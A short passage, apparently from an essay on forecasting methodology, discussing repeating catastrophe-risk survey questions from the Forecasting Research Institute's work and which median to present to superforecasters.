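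Questions about catastrophe would be the most useful ones to repeat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, in which respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. The 2022 tournament used the same death toll to define a catastrophe. But the institute would have to decide which median to show, since a superforecaster might respond very differently to the experts' median than to the median of other superforecasters.
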